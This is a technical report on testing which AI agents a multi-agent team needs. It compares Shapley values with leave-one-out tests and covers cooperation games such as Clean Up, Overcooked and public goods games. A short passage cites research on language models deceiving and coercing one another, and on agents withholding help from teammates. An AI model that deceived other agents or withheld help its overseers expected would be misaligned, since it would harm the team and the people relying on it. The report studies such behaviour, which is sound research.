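The third row shows that the Banzhaf index can be misleading about how much an agent is needed. After one agent leaves the four-agent project, the remaining three are all indispensable, yet their Banzhaf scores fall from 3/8 to 1/4. The index is calculated as if each of the other agents had an even chance of taking part, so the chance that both of the others do is only 1/4.

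Real partners usually deliver more than half the time. If each of the other three delivers with probability $q$, the chance that exactly two of them do is $3q^2(1-q)$, which is 0.243 when $q = 0.9$. An agent that is sure to deliver would then spend 4 tokens to raise its own expected benefit by 2.43 and the other three agents' expected benefits by 7.29 in total. When the agent chooses, its contribution is needed and withdrawable, even though it will probably turn out to be redundant.

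### Credit is not the same as need

A positive Shapley value doesn't show that the group needed an agent's contribution, because most of the teams in the calculation never existed. When a task needs any three of four agents, each agent scores 1/4 because it would have been pivotal in a group of three. But all four acted, so any one of them could have withdrawn without harming the rest.

A leave-one-out effect of zero also does not show that an agent did nothing. The four contributors have the same effect as the idle fifth agent, although each of them spent 4 tokens and did work that the project could have used. A tester who removed every agent with an effect of zero would remove all five.

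*Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference precisely for debate graphs, in which arguments support or attack each other and a formula calculates each one's final strength. Its *counterfactuality* principle requires the sign of a set of arguments' contribution to a claim to match the effect of removing the set. If the contribution is positive, removing the set must weaken the claim, and if it is zero, removing the set must leave the claim's strength unchanged.

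Scores based on removal satisfy this principle by definition. Naudot and colleagues found that Shapley-based scores violate it under all five formulas they examined. Their paper is about arguments rather than agents that could benefit from withdrawing, but the same violation occurs in the four-agent project, where each agent has a positive Shapley value even though removing any one of them changes nothing.

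Removing a set of contributors can even have the opposite effect to removing each member alone. In one of Naudot and colleagues' graphs, two arguments each weaken the main claim when considered alone, but together they strengthen it. Similarly, a team whose two managers give conflicting instructions might do better if either manager were removed but worse if both were. A tester who checked each manager separately might then wrongly remove both.

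Naudot and colleagues also define a version of the Shapley value that treats a chosen set as a single player. This is useful when one company controls several agents and could withdraw them together. If A and B act as one player in the four-agent project, there are three players (the pair, C and D), who can arrive in six orders. The pair completes the winning group in four of those orders, so it scores 2/3, more than the combined 1/2 that A and B get as separate players. The project can succeed without A or without B, but not without both, so an owner who controls both can threaten to make it fail.

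### Redundant agents in language-model teams

Jiang and colleagues show that removing one agent at a time can be a very poor way to measure contributions in a team of language models. In their example, three agents all give the same perfect answer, which earns 14 points whether one, two or all three of them supply it. Removing any one agent leaves the score unchanged, so every leave-one-out effect is zero, although each agent's Shapley value is 14/3 points.

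Jiang and colleagues also tested three agents on 50 questions from HealthBench, a set of medical questions whose answers are graded against a checklist. Each agent handled a separate part of the question. The researchers calculated exact Shapley values by grading every combination of the agents' answers, then tested how well methods that need less computation reproduced them. Leave-one-out effects had a rank correlation of 0.575 with the Shapley values.

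In one of these cases, the Shapley values were 3 points for A, 11 for B and 0 for C, while the leave-one-out effects were 0, 8 and 0. If C added nothing to any combination, A alone would have earned 6 points, B alone 14, and the two together also 14. On this reading, B could supply everything that A did, so A's work was entirely redundant in the full team, although Jiang and colleagues present the case as one without redundancy.

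Giving each agent an identical clone necessarily reduced the correlation for leave-one-out to zero, because every agent's clone could cover for it. The paper reports exactly the same figures for its other methods with and without clones. The test therefore confirms the weakness of leave-one-out, but it is not separate evidence that the alternatives handle redundancy well.

Lu and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about leave-one-out. In the teams whose agents they deleted or switched to another model, they compared leave-one-out effects with Shapley values calculated from every combination of agents. For deletion, the rank correlation averaged 0.82, and leave-one-out used a third to a half as many tokens. Across all the interventions they tried, including rewriting an agent's instructions, Shapley values took 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out.

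They also checked whether the choice of method affected practical decisions. They ranked the agents by how much changing them seemed to help, changed them in that order, and averaged the team's success rate over the number of agents changed. When the ranking used leave-one-out effects instead of Shapley values, teams did only 0.4 percentage points worse on average, and never more than 4 points worse.

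These findings are compatible because most of Lu and colleagues' teams contained an agent that no other agent could replace, such as the Coder in the programming teams. Both methods ranked such an agent first, and the average correlation for deletion in the programming teams was 0.98. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the essential agent always present, the correlation among the remaining agents dropped by 0.113 on average. An orchestrator had a similar effect on the rankings.

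The office teams had no such agent unless they included an orchestrator. Two of their five workers had identical roles and tools for handling customers and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. The correlation between the two methods was 0.50 when the workers acted independently and 0.10 when they shared findings. Some of this disagreement may be noise, since small errors can reorder five agents whose effects are all close to zero. But the correlations were also low, at 0.36 and 0.10, when Lu and colleagues built the teams on a different model.

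The two papers also used different measures of correlation, and Jiang and colleagues scored agents on single questions while Lu and colleagues averaged scores over 100 tasks. An agent that is redundant on nine tasks and indispensable on the tenth has no effect on the nine but a positive average effect. Averaging therefore hides some failures that appear when a tester asks who was needed on a particular task.

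Leave-one-out is a sensible way to look for a bottleneck, because a bottleneck is an agent whose removal alone does damage. It also correctly shows whether one agent could withdraw while the others carried on as before, but it doesn't show which agents an operator could safely delete together.

### Finding the smallest sets that work

To find out who can stand in for whom, a tester can run the full team and then remove each agent in turn. Any agent whose removal destroys the result has no substitute. If removing an agent has little effect, the tester can then remove it together with each of the others. In the four-agent project, removing any one agent has little effect, but removing any of the six pairs causes failure. In a team where any one of three agents could do the whole job, even removing a pair would have little effect, and the tester would have to remove all three.

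For a pair, the tester can calculate how much the joint removal differs from what the single removals would predict:

$$I_{AB} = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{A\}) - v(N \setminus \{B\}) + v(N \setminus \{A,B\}).$$

In the four-agent project this is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. A negative value means that removing both agents does more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone, as happens when each can cover for the other. A value near zero means that the effect of removing both about equals that sum, at least with the rest of the team in place.

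The most useful record is a list of the smallest sets of agents that achieve the result. A set belongs on the list if it achieves the result and no smaller set inside it does. Van de Kragt and colleagues' groups agreed on a set of this kind before they paid. For the four-agent project, the list is ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. For the medical diagnosis, it is C and AB. If adding an agent never spoils the result, an agent that appears in every set is indispensable, an agent that appears in only some sets has a possible substitute, and an agent that appears in none can be removed without affecting the result, whoever else is present.

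A quick way to find one such set is to remove agents from the full team one at a time, putting an agent back whenever the team fails without it. Repeating this in a different order may produce a different set. However, the method can miss smaller sets if some agents get in each other's way, because a large team may then fail even though a smaller team inside it would succeed. Language-model agents sometimes do interfere with each other. When Lu and colleagues built their teams on models other than GPT-5.4, deleting the agent whose removal looked most beneficial raised success in 83 per cent of settings, and the average gain across all settings was 6.4 points.

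The number of teams to test grows quickly with the number of agents. With $n$ agents, there are $n$ ways to remove one, $n(n-1)/2$ ways to remove two, and $2^n - 1$ possible teams with at least one member.

| Agents | Full team and single removals | Pairs | All possible teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 6 | 7 | 15 | 63 |
| 10 | 11 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 21 | 190 | 1,048,575 |

In a team of 20, the tester can often still test every pair, but there are 15,504 ways to remove five agents. To get the total number of runs, the tester has to multiply the number of combinations by the number of tasks and the number of repeats.

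When there are too many combinations to test, a tester can estimate Shapley values from random orders of the agents. The tester starts with no agents, adds them one at a time in each order, and records how the result changes at each step, so each order gives a figure for every agent. In the four-agent project, an agent's figure is 1 in a quarter of the orders and 0 in the rest. After 100 random orders, the estimate of 0.25 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Sampling is less reliable for listing all the smallest sets, because the draws may never include the one combination in which an agent has no substitute. If a particular set matters, for example because one company controls all its members, testing it directly is better.

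### Reading the sets from a transcript

Jiang and colleagues propose SLIC, a method that takes less computation because it needs no runs with agents missing. A language model reads the record of one run and traces each point that earned marks back to the statements it depended on. The method then finds the smallest sets of agents that support each point and uses those sets to calculate Shapley values. If B supplied a piece of evidence and E used it in the answer, the set is BE. An agent that merely reworded the evidence gets no credit, because the answer was supported without the rewording.

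On the 50 medical questions, the results had a rank correlation of 0.814 with the exact Shapley values, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out. Getting them took about 14 model calls per question instead of 55, while grading every combination took 96. In an extension with four agents, the correlation was 0.665, compared with 0.443 for leave-one-out.

The method's errors matter more here than its average score suggests, because one recurring error is overlooking a substitute. In one case, agents A and B both pointed out that a patient's ulcers could be leishmaniasis, a parasitic infection. Either answer was enough to earn the 7 points available. SLIC treated B's more definite wording as a failure to meet the criterion and gave all the credit to A, which made A look indispensable.

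Jiang and colleagues checked the links their method found by removing the supporting statements from an agent's context and running the agent again, which confirmed 149 of 160 links. The agent made the expected point about 96 per cent of the time with the supporting statements and about 2 per cent without them. This is good evidence that the links the method finds are real, but the check wasn't designed to detect links the method misses. A tester also can't tell from a transcript whether an idle agent would have stepped in if another had been absent. To find out, the tester has to remove the other agent and let the team run.

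### When results vary from run to run

So far, the four-agent project has succeeded or failed with certainty. If each agent instead delivers with probability 0.9, the full team succeeds about 95 per cent of the time and any team of three about 73 per cent, so the leave-one-out effect is about 22 percentage points. A tester would see this value of having a spare by running both teams many times, but would find that no agent was needed by replaying a single run in which all four delivered.

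Smaller effects are much harder to detect. If a team succeeds half the time, comparing 100 independent runs of the full team with 100 runs of a reduced team gives a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Shrinking the margin to 2.6 points, the typical effect of deletion in Lu and colleagues' teams, would take about 2,800 runs of each team. Using the same tasks for both teams usually reduces the number of runs needed, since some tasks are hard for both teams.

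The pair calculation is even noisier because it combines the success rates of four teams. With 100 runs of each team, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. That many runs can detect two agents whose joint removal makes the project fail, but not two whose contributions only partly overlap. A result of "no significant effect" can therefore mean that an agent has a substitute, that it adds nothing, or that the test had too few runs.

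Grading can add variation even when the agents' answers are fixed. Jiang and colleagues had a model grade the same answers three times, using a setting meant to make its output repeatable. The three grades disagreed on 5 per cent of the 206 checklist items for the full team, and on 22 per cent for at least one combination of agents. The researchers left the disputed items out of their main comparison, so their correlations cover only items that were graded consistently.

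Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. A team of ten has 45 pairs, and at the usual 5 per cent significance level about two of them would appear to matter by chance even if none did. A tester can use a small number of runs to find the pairs that seem to matter, then test only those on fresh runs. This takes fewer runs than testing every pair thoroughly, and it prevents the same chance result from being used both to select a pair and to confirm that it matters.

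## Testing agents in long games and joint tasks

In most of the games so far, a contribution was a single choice, such as paying 2 units into a pool. An agent that moves through a simulated world step by step may instead contribute through hundreds of small actions. Removing one action would probably change nothing, but removing all of them could ruin the group. A tester therefore has to decide how many of these actions to withdraw and what the agent would do with the time it saved.

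### The river and the orchard

Clean Up, a simple video game, is a common setting for this problem. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents to play it in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat. Waste builds up in a river some distance from the orchard. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing when waste covers 40 per cent of it. An agent can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but cleaning earns no points and takes time the agent could have spent picking apples. Each game starts with the river too dirty for apples to grow, so at least one agent has to clean before any can eat.

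An agent that leaves the river gains immediately, but the harm comes later as the waste builds up. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues call a social dilemma *intertemporal* if withholding a contribution is the best choice over any short enough period. A tester who counts points for only a few dozen steps after an agent withdraws could therefore find that the agent gained, even if it would have lost over the whole game.

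The tester also has to choose how to measure contribution. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues count the waste that agents remove, but a tester could also count the steps they spend cleaning. The two measures differ when cleaning is unreliable. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the game in which the cleaning beam fails half the time. Waste removed is the better measure of what the other agents received, but it leaves out failed attempts, so steps are the better measure of what the cleaning agent gave up.

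### Reading a Schelling diagram

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, divides behaviour into contributing and not contributing and plots the payoff from each against the number of other contributors. Let $C(k)$ be a contributor's payoff when $k$ others contribute, and $D(k)$ a non-contributor's payoff when $k$ others contribute. The gap between the curves is the effect on an agent of its own withdrawal:

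$$\Delta_{\text{own}} = D(k) - C(k).$$

The effect on the others comes from the slopes of the curves. After the withdrawal, each of the $k$ other contributors has one fewer contributor around it, and so does each of the $n-1-k$ non-contributors:

$$\Delta_{\text{others}} = k\,[C(k-1) - C(k)] + (n-1-k)\,[D(k) - D(k+1)].$$

The table uses made-up payoffs for a game with five agents.

| Other agents that clean | Payoff from cleaning | Payoff from not cleaning | Own effect of withdrawing | Effect on the other four |
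|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −160 |
| 1 | 50 | 40 | −10 | −190 |
| 2 | 70 | 90 | +20 | −60 |
| 3 | 70 | 100 | +30 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 100 | +30 | 0 |

The group needs an agent's cleaning if at most one other agent cleans, but self-interest is enough to explain that work. A third cleaner gives up 20 points and the others gain 60 in total, so its work is both needed and withdrawable. Fourth and fifth cleaners are redundant, although the group's total would fall from 350 points to 170 if four of five cleaners left together. Selfish agents could settle on two cleaners, since neither would gain by leaving and no third agent would gain by joining. The group would then earn 370 points, compared with 410 with three cleaners.

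Hughes, Leibo and colleagues use the two curves to define a social dilemma. Everyone must do better when all contribute than when nobody does, so $C(n-1) > D(0)$. Contributing must also pay better when all the others contribute than when none do, so $C(n-1) > C(0)$. Finally, not contributing must pay more than contributing in at least one of two situations:

- *Fear*: $D(k) > C(k)$ when few others contribute, so a contributor risks being exploited.
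- *Greed*: $D(k) > C(k)$ when many others contribute, so an agent can exploit their work.

The made-up game meets the greed condition but not the fear condition. That is enough for the looser definition of a social dilemma, even though contributing is sometimes the selfish choice. Under the stricter definition at the start of the report, holding back always gives a player a higher reward. A tester who knows only that a game meets the looser definition still has to find out how many others were contributing before calling a contribution withdrawable.

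### People in Clean Up

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play Clean Up in groups of five and paid them according to their scores. Each group played 14 games of about two minutes. In half of them, every player had a different colour and a display showed how much each had cleaned recently. In the other half, a player's four partners all looked alike. Groups averaged 396 steps of cleaning and 1,227 points when players were identifiable, compared with 337 steps and 982 points when they were anonymous.

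Within a group, players who cleaned more than average ate fewer apples than average, by 0.97 apples for each extra step of cleaning. Across groups, however, each additional step of average cleaning was associated with 3.69 more apples per member.

To draw a Schelling diagram, the researchers had to divide players into contributors and non-contributors. They used a statistical method that makes the amounts of cleaning within each category as similar as possible, which put the boundary at 76 steps. The average player cleaned for about 79 steps in the identifiable games and 67 in the anonymous ones, so the boundary is close to the average, and a "non-contributor" may have cleaned for 75 steps. The gap between the curves therefore reflects the difference between more cleaning and less, whereas a withdrawal test would usually compare cleaning with none.

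The table shows the average number of apples per player at the two ends of the diagram.

| | Player contributes | Player does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| None of the other four contribute | 150.0 | 109.6 |
| All of the other four contribute | 372.2 | 465.5 |

These figures meet the greed condition but not the fear condition, as in the made-up game. Taken at face value, a player would gain about 93 apples by withdrawing if all its partners contribute, but would lose about 40 by withdrawing if none of them do.

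### What the correlations leave open

The two slopes look like evidence that cleaning is both needed and withdrawable, but they support only the first of these. Suppose that a step of cleaning costs the cleaner $c$ apples and brings $b$ apples to each of the five players, including the cleaner. Everyone in a group receives the same benefit, so players' results differ only by what they gave up, and the slope within groups is $-c$. If every member cleans for one more step, each loses $c$ and receives $5b$, so the slope between groups is $5b - c$. The human data then give

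$$c = 0.97, \qquad b = \frac{3.69 + 0.97}{5} \approx 0.93 .$$

A player who cleaned for one step less would gain $c - b$, or about 0.04 apples, and the other four would lose about 3.7. Given the margins of error of the two slopes, the player's own gain could just as well be a small loss. The slope within groups would be negative even if cleaning clearly left the player who did it with more apples. The same thing happened in the four-player token game with a multiplier of 6, where the player who held back finished ahead of the others but would have earned more by contributing.

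This calculation assumes that the slopes reflect cause and effect, which is doubtful because players chose how much to clean. Skilled players might clean quickly and still pick many apples, which would make cleaning seem to reduce a player's harvest less than it does for most people. A player might also start cleaning because the apples had run out, in which case the poor harvest caused the cleaning. Groups that cleaned more also tended to take turns at the river, which was associated with higher earnings, and they may have coordinated better in other ways.

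Hughes, Zhu and colleagues controlled whether players could identify one another, and every group played under both conditions. This is good evidence that visibility increased cleaning and earnings. But visibility changed for all five players at once, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if one player had stopped cleaning. The payoff analysis also counts only apples and leaves out the fines that players could impose on one another. A fine took 40 points from its target, so holding back may have been less profitable than it appears from the apple counts.

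### Replacing one agent's behaviour

With trained agents, a tester can intervene directly. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues did so for their Schelling diagram of Clean Up. They removed some agents' ability to clean, gave the others a small reward for the group's success so that they would clean, and trained each mix of agents. This avoids the problem of agents choosing their own category. But it compares groups that learned to play under different conditions, and an established group could react differently if one member suddenly stopped cleaning.

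To test an established group, the tester freezes all five agents' policies so that none of them learns during the test. A policy is the set of rules that turns what an agent observes into actions. The group then plays once with its original members and once with a replacement for one agent, starting from the same positions and the same amount of waste. The tester compares the replacement's points with the original agent's, and does the same for the other four.

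The replacement has to be good at whatever it does instead of cleaning. If the tester only switches off the agent's cleaning beam, the agent may still spend half the game walking to the river and trying to fire it. It would lose the benefit of cleaning without gaining time to eat, so its cleaning would look less withdrawable than it is. A policy trained to pick apples without being able to clean is a better reference action.

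The other agents' policies stay the same, but their actions can change. For example, an agent may be more likely to clean when it sees a dirty river. The test therefore includes the other agents' immediate responses. Replaying their recorded actions would rule out these responses, but it makes little sense in a world that changes as agents act. An agent that stepped left to pick an apple in the original game might now walk into another agent or find the apple gone.

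The tester needs many repetitions because apples and waste appear at random. The tester can reduce the noise by running both versions of a game with the same random seed, the number that determines a simulation's chance events. This works best if the simulation draws its random numbers for waste and apples separately from those for the agents' choices. Even then, the two versions become less alike as the agents' behaviour changes. Repeating the game with the same five agents measures how much that group needs one of them. To draw conclusions about the training method, the tester also has to train new groups from scratch.

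### Training a best response

A replacement that never cleans is only one alternative. The agent might earn most by cleaning just enough to prevent the apples from disappearing, or by cleaning only when nobody else does. To look for such alternatives, the tester can keep the other four policies frozen and train a new agent in the remaining place to earn as many points as possible. The gain from deviating is

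$$\text{gain}_i = \max_{\pi} V_i(\pi, \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $V_i$ is the average total reward in agent $i$'s place, $\pi_i$ is its original policy, $\pi_{-i}$ are the other agents' policies, and $\pi$ ranges over all the policies it could have used.

Training finds a good policy, but not necessarily the best one. If the new agent earns more than the original, the tester has found a profitable deviation, but if it earns no more, the training may have failed to find one that exists. The tester should train several candidates from different starting points, including the original policy, and check that they at least match a simple policy that only picks apples.

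A higher score also doesn't prove that the original agent was making a sacrifice, because the new agent might clean just as much and be better at finding apples. The tester has to check how much the new agent cleans, and can train a second new agent that must clean as much as the original did. The difference between the two new agents' scores is then how much the cleaning lowers the score, separate from any difference in skill.

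The result also depends on which reward the tester counts. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues trained some agents with a form of guilt, which subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when it is ahead of the others. In a simple version, the penalty is $\beta$ times the agent's average lead over each other agent. In the made-up game, a third cleaner that withdraws gets 90 points instead of 70 and finishes 40 points ahead of each of the two remaining cleaners. Its lead averaged over the other four agents is 20, so the penalty outweighs the gain if $\beta$ is above 1. Its cleaning is then withdrawable when the tester counts points, but not when the tester counts the reward that the agent learned to maximise. A test of whether the agent gives something up for others should use the points.

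Groups of five agents with this form of guilt kept the orchard productive, and two of the five did most of the cleaning. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues describe such agents as "quite exploitable" because cooperation succeeded only if the whole group had this preference. This suggests that a selfish newcomer could benefit from their work, and training a best response to the group would measure how much.

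### Volunteering, labour and restraint

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, October 2026) compares learning agents in three games that require different kinds of contribution. Many earlier agents designed to care about others had direct access to the others' rewards. Mohamed and colleagues' agents instead learn to predict their own reward and apply that prediction to what they see happening to others. For example, an agent that has learned that eating an apple earns it a point can estimate how well another agent is doing by watching it eat apples.

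In *Escape Room* with five agents, a door opens only if at least three volunteer to pull a lever at the same moment. Each agent that pulls loses 1 point, and each agent waiting at the open door gains 10. If three pull and two wait, the group earns 17. A volunteer that stayed still would avoid losing 1 point but deprive the two waiting agents of 10 points each, so its contribution is needed and could be withdrawn. If four pulled and one waited, any of the four could go to the door instead and gain 11 points without harming anyone.

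Clean Up requires work, and an agent's share of it can vary widely. The table shows averages over eight training runs for three of the many kinds of agent that Mohamed and colleagues tested, again in groups of five.

| Agents | Apples for the group | Apples for the poorest agent | Who cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concern for others | 248 | 5 | Agents rarely cleaned |
| Value the others' average outcome, with access to their real rewards | 1,530 | 0 | The two poorest did 96% |
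| Dislike inequality, with estimated rewards | 1,353 | 252 | Each did about a fifth |

The group with the largest harvest split into eaters and cleaners. Its poorest agent ended with no apples, so it couldn't have done worse by withdrawing unless the others fined it for stopping. In the third group, it is less clear whether an agent would gain by withdrawing. If it stopped cleaning, it would have more time to eat, but it might lose more than it gained if the other four didn't make up for its fifth of the cleaning and the river got dirtier. A tester would have to replace the agent to find out.

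In *Commons Harvest*, apples regrow only near other apples, so agents have to leave some uneaten. In Hughes, Leibo and colleagues' version, an empty spot grows a new apple with a probability of 0.05 per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.005 if one remains and zero if none do. Because an agent contributes by leaving apples uneaten, the usual test makes it look harmful. If the tester deletes a restrained agent or makes it stand still, it eats nothing and the others have more apples. To withdraw the restraint, the tester has to replace the agent with one that eats whatever it can reach.

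Restraint can also benefit the agent itself, since it may return to the same patch later. In Mohamed and colleagues' groups of seven, agents with no concern for others collected 211 apples, and the best agents that used estimated rewards collected 416. But control agents that also ignored the others, and differed from the first kind only in the scale of their own reward, collected 302. The poorest member of the control group also earned more than the poorest member of any other kind of group. So a well-preserved orchard is weak evidence that agents are holding back for one another.

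The division of the harvest also matters. The most productive groups in Commons Harvest collected 744 apples, but their poorest agents averaged about 3. If most agents hold back and one eats the surplus, the others probably lose by their restraint, and only that one agent benefits much. Mohamed and colleagues found a similar pattern in Escape Room, where the same agents lost reward by pulling the lever in every episode unless the researchers added a record of who had been ahead in earlier episodes. With that record, agents shared the loss, but the group earned only about a quarter of the best possible total.

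### Relying on a partner in a shared kitchen

Agents can depend on one another without any of them making a sacrifice. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measured dependence in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. The paper describes each action by the conditions it requires and the conditions it creates. If one cook's action creates a condition that the other cook's action requires, the two actions are interdependent. For example, one cook might put an onion on a counter and the other pick it up.

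Some handovers, such as passing an onion back and forth, achieve nothing. Biswas and colleagues therefore call an interdependence *constructive* only if the object ends up as part of the goal, such as a finished soup, and does not loop back. This means that the giver never receives it again in the same state, and the receiver has not held it in that state before.

The researchers tested four published agents, called COLE, MEP, HSP and FCP, which their developers had trained with varied simulated partners so that they could work with strangers. They recruited 36 students to play with the agents, five for a pilot and 31 for the final study. In one kitchen, either cook could do the whole job alone, while the second kitchen was divided so that both cooks had to contribute to finish a soup. The table shows averages for teams of one person and one agent. An offer is an action by the person that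 the agent could have used, such as leaving an onion on the counter.

| Agent | Open kitchen: score | Constructive interdependencies | Offers not taken up | Divided kitchen: score | Constructive interdependencies | Offers not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
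| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In the open kitchen, COLE's teams scored highest but averaged fewer than two constructive interdependencies. Across teams, the correlation between score and constructive interdependence was only 0.19 in the open kitchen, compared with 0.81 in the divided kitchen. When agents played with copies of themselves in the open kitchen, COLE and HSP both scored 120, but COLE's teams had 10.2 constructive interdependencies and HSP's had 1.8.

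These results support Biswas and colleagues' main conclusion, that a high score doesn't show that two agents worked together. The high correlation in the divided kitchen is less informative about the agents, because the layout forces the score and the number of constructive interdependencies to rise together, whatever the agents are like. The average score there is about five times the number of constructive interdependencies for all four agents, as would happen if every soup needed the same number of handovers. The offers that agents ignored are also hard to interpret, because a person might put an onion down without meaning to offer it.

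A contribution that creates constructive interdependence may not be needed. In the open kitchen, a cook who uses an onion that a teammate left on the counter could often have fetched one. To find out whether the team needed the handover, a tester would have to remove it and let the receiver continue. Biswas and colleagues' training experiment suggests that many handovers are optional. When they rewarded three of the agents for constructive interdependence as well as for soup, the agents learned to produce more constructive interdependence, but their task scores stayed about the same.

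The measure can also miss contributions. A cook who makes every soup alone contributes a lot without creating any interdependence. In Clean Up, an agent needs an apple to be present before eating it, but the cleaner's action only removes waste, and the apple grows later by chance. Matching the effects of one action to the requirements of another would therefore record no link between cleaning and eating, even though nobody could eat for long without the cleaning.

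Overcooked also does not test whether an agent will give up reward to help its partner, because both cooks receive the same reward for each soup. A tester could change this by giving each cook a bonus for the soups it serves itself. In the open kitchen, a cook who passed an onion to a busy partner might then help the team finish sooner but lose its own bonus. The tester could compare each cook's reward with what it would have received if the first cook had kept the onion.

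## Telling unwillingness from inability and habit

A cook who leaves an onion on the counter instead of passing it to a busy partner may be protecting a bonus, may not have noticed that the partner needed the onion, or may have tried to pass it and failed. The two effects of withdrawal are the same in each case, because they measure how an action changed everyone's payoffs, not why the agent chose it. Similarly, an agent that contributes at a loss may care about the others, may be following an instruction, or may be doing what it does in every game.

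*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, distinguishes an agent's capability to perform an action from its propensity to do so in practice. An unwilling agent has the capability but lacks the propensity. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which evaluates how language models persuade, deceive and coerce one another, separates intent, attempt and effect. An agent that sends a file to the wrong teammate has tried to help but had no effect, so a withdrawal test would record nothing.

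### Controls for competing explanations

To find the cause of a choice, a tester can change one thing that matters under one explanation and not under the others.

| Possible explanation | What the tester changes | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The agent withholds because another step goes wrong | Software takes over that step | The agent contributes |
| It withholds because it can't carry out the action | The agent earns a large reward for the same action | It still fails |
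| It withholds because it miscalculates | The prompt states what each choice leads to | It contributes |
| It withholds because it is unwilling | The agent earns a reward for the same action | It contributes only when rewarded |
| It contributes because of an instruction | The prompt states a different goal | Its contributions follow the goal |
| It contributes out of habit | The contribution no longer helps anyone | It contributes as before |
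| It contributes out of concern for others | The others gain more, at the same cost to the agent | It contributes more |

It is hard to check whether a model understands the rules of a game. Huynh and colleagues asked the five models in their collective-risk game eight questions about the rules, such as the group's target and the largest allowed payment. All 3,600 answers were correct, but they were numbers given in the prompt, so they don't show whether the models could use the rules they had read.

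Quizzes have a similar weakness with people. *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* (Strømland, Koppel and colleagues, 2024) discusses a study by Wang and colleagues in which participants had to pass a quiz on the game's incentives before they could continue. Wang and colleagues reported that at most 4 per cent misunderstood the game, but in one of the study's two experiments, 74 per cent got a different comprehension question wrong after the quiz. The estimate evidently depends on which question is used. Asking people whether they understood is even less reliable, since someone who has misunderstood a game may not know it.

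To separate habit from concern for others, a tester can split the return in the linear public goods game into two parts. Let $a$ be what a token returns to the player who gives it, and $b$ what it returns to each other player. Then

$$u_i = y - (1-a)\,g_i + b\sum_{j \neq i} g_j .$$

In the usual game, $b$ equals $a$, so the two can't vary separately. Raising $b$ alone makes each token more useful without changing what the contributor gives up. If $b$ is zero, the contributor still gives up the same amount but helps nobody.

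Burton-Chellew and Guérin ran a human version of the zero-benefit test by replacing people's groupmates with computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. Most participants' play still showed confusion about the payoffs. The collective-risk game at zero risk is an equivalent test for language models, and most of them contributed anyway. A prompt for this test has to state that the contribution changes nobody's payoff. Telling a model that its partners are computers would not be enough, because in most of these experiments they already are.

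People don't always respond to a larger benefit either. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports no significant rise in contributions when the return was higher, including in a version with beneficiaries who made no choice themselves. This fits people giving out of habit or a social norm better than people calculating how much good each contribution does, though the study could have missed a small effect.

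Huynh and colleagues tested for the effect of instructions by changing the stated goal in their selfish prompt. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (2026) uses paired prompts about civic disputes for a related purpose. Some prompts ask for help that a cooperative assistant should be able to give, while others push the model to leave out facts or claim a consensus that doesn't exist. A model that writes a fair summary for the first kind of prompt and a slanted one for the second has shown that it can be fair. The paper scores refusals separately, so a model doesn't look cooperative merely for declining a suspicious request.

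Habit may also explain why some models cooperate less when they reason at length. Shirado (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less and enforced norms less, and compared this to "spontaneous giving and calculated greed" in humans. On this view, models that don't reason at length give by default. But reasoning models also differ from other models in their training, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that o3-mini gave more when they raised its reasoning setting. A better test would vary the amount of reasoning within one model, both when contributing benefits others and when it doesn't.

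### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate unwillingness from inability in teams where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten agents play a 20-round game with 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with its own set. Every agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as many times as it likes.

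An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits. The sender of a piece keeps a copy, so sending neither costs nor earns anything. An agent can also send a false value, but only the recipient is penalised as a result. Every agent is prompted to maximise the system's overall revenue and to cooperate with the others.

If a teammate can't get a piece elsewhere and would use it to finish a task, withdrawing it has a negative effect on the others and exactly zero effect on the sender. The contribution is needed, and it only just counts as withdrawable. A selfish agent has no reason to send or withhold the piece, but an agent that follows the stated goal should always send it.

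To find out how much a team could achieve, Yadav and colleagues ran a simple program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. A task takes two rounds, one to request the pieces and one to submit the result, so ten agents with two tasks each should complete about 200 in 20 rounds. The program averaged 204, slightly more because copies of the pieces spread as the game goes on.

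The researchers tested eight models from 2025, so the results don't describe current models. Each game used ten copies of one model, and each condition had five games. In the *automated-request* condition, the system requested all the missing pieces for the agents, who decided whether to send them. In the *automated-fulfilment* condition, the agents made the requests and the system answered all of them truthfully. The table gives completed tasks, with the last three columns as percentages of the 204-task ceiling.

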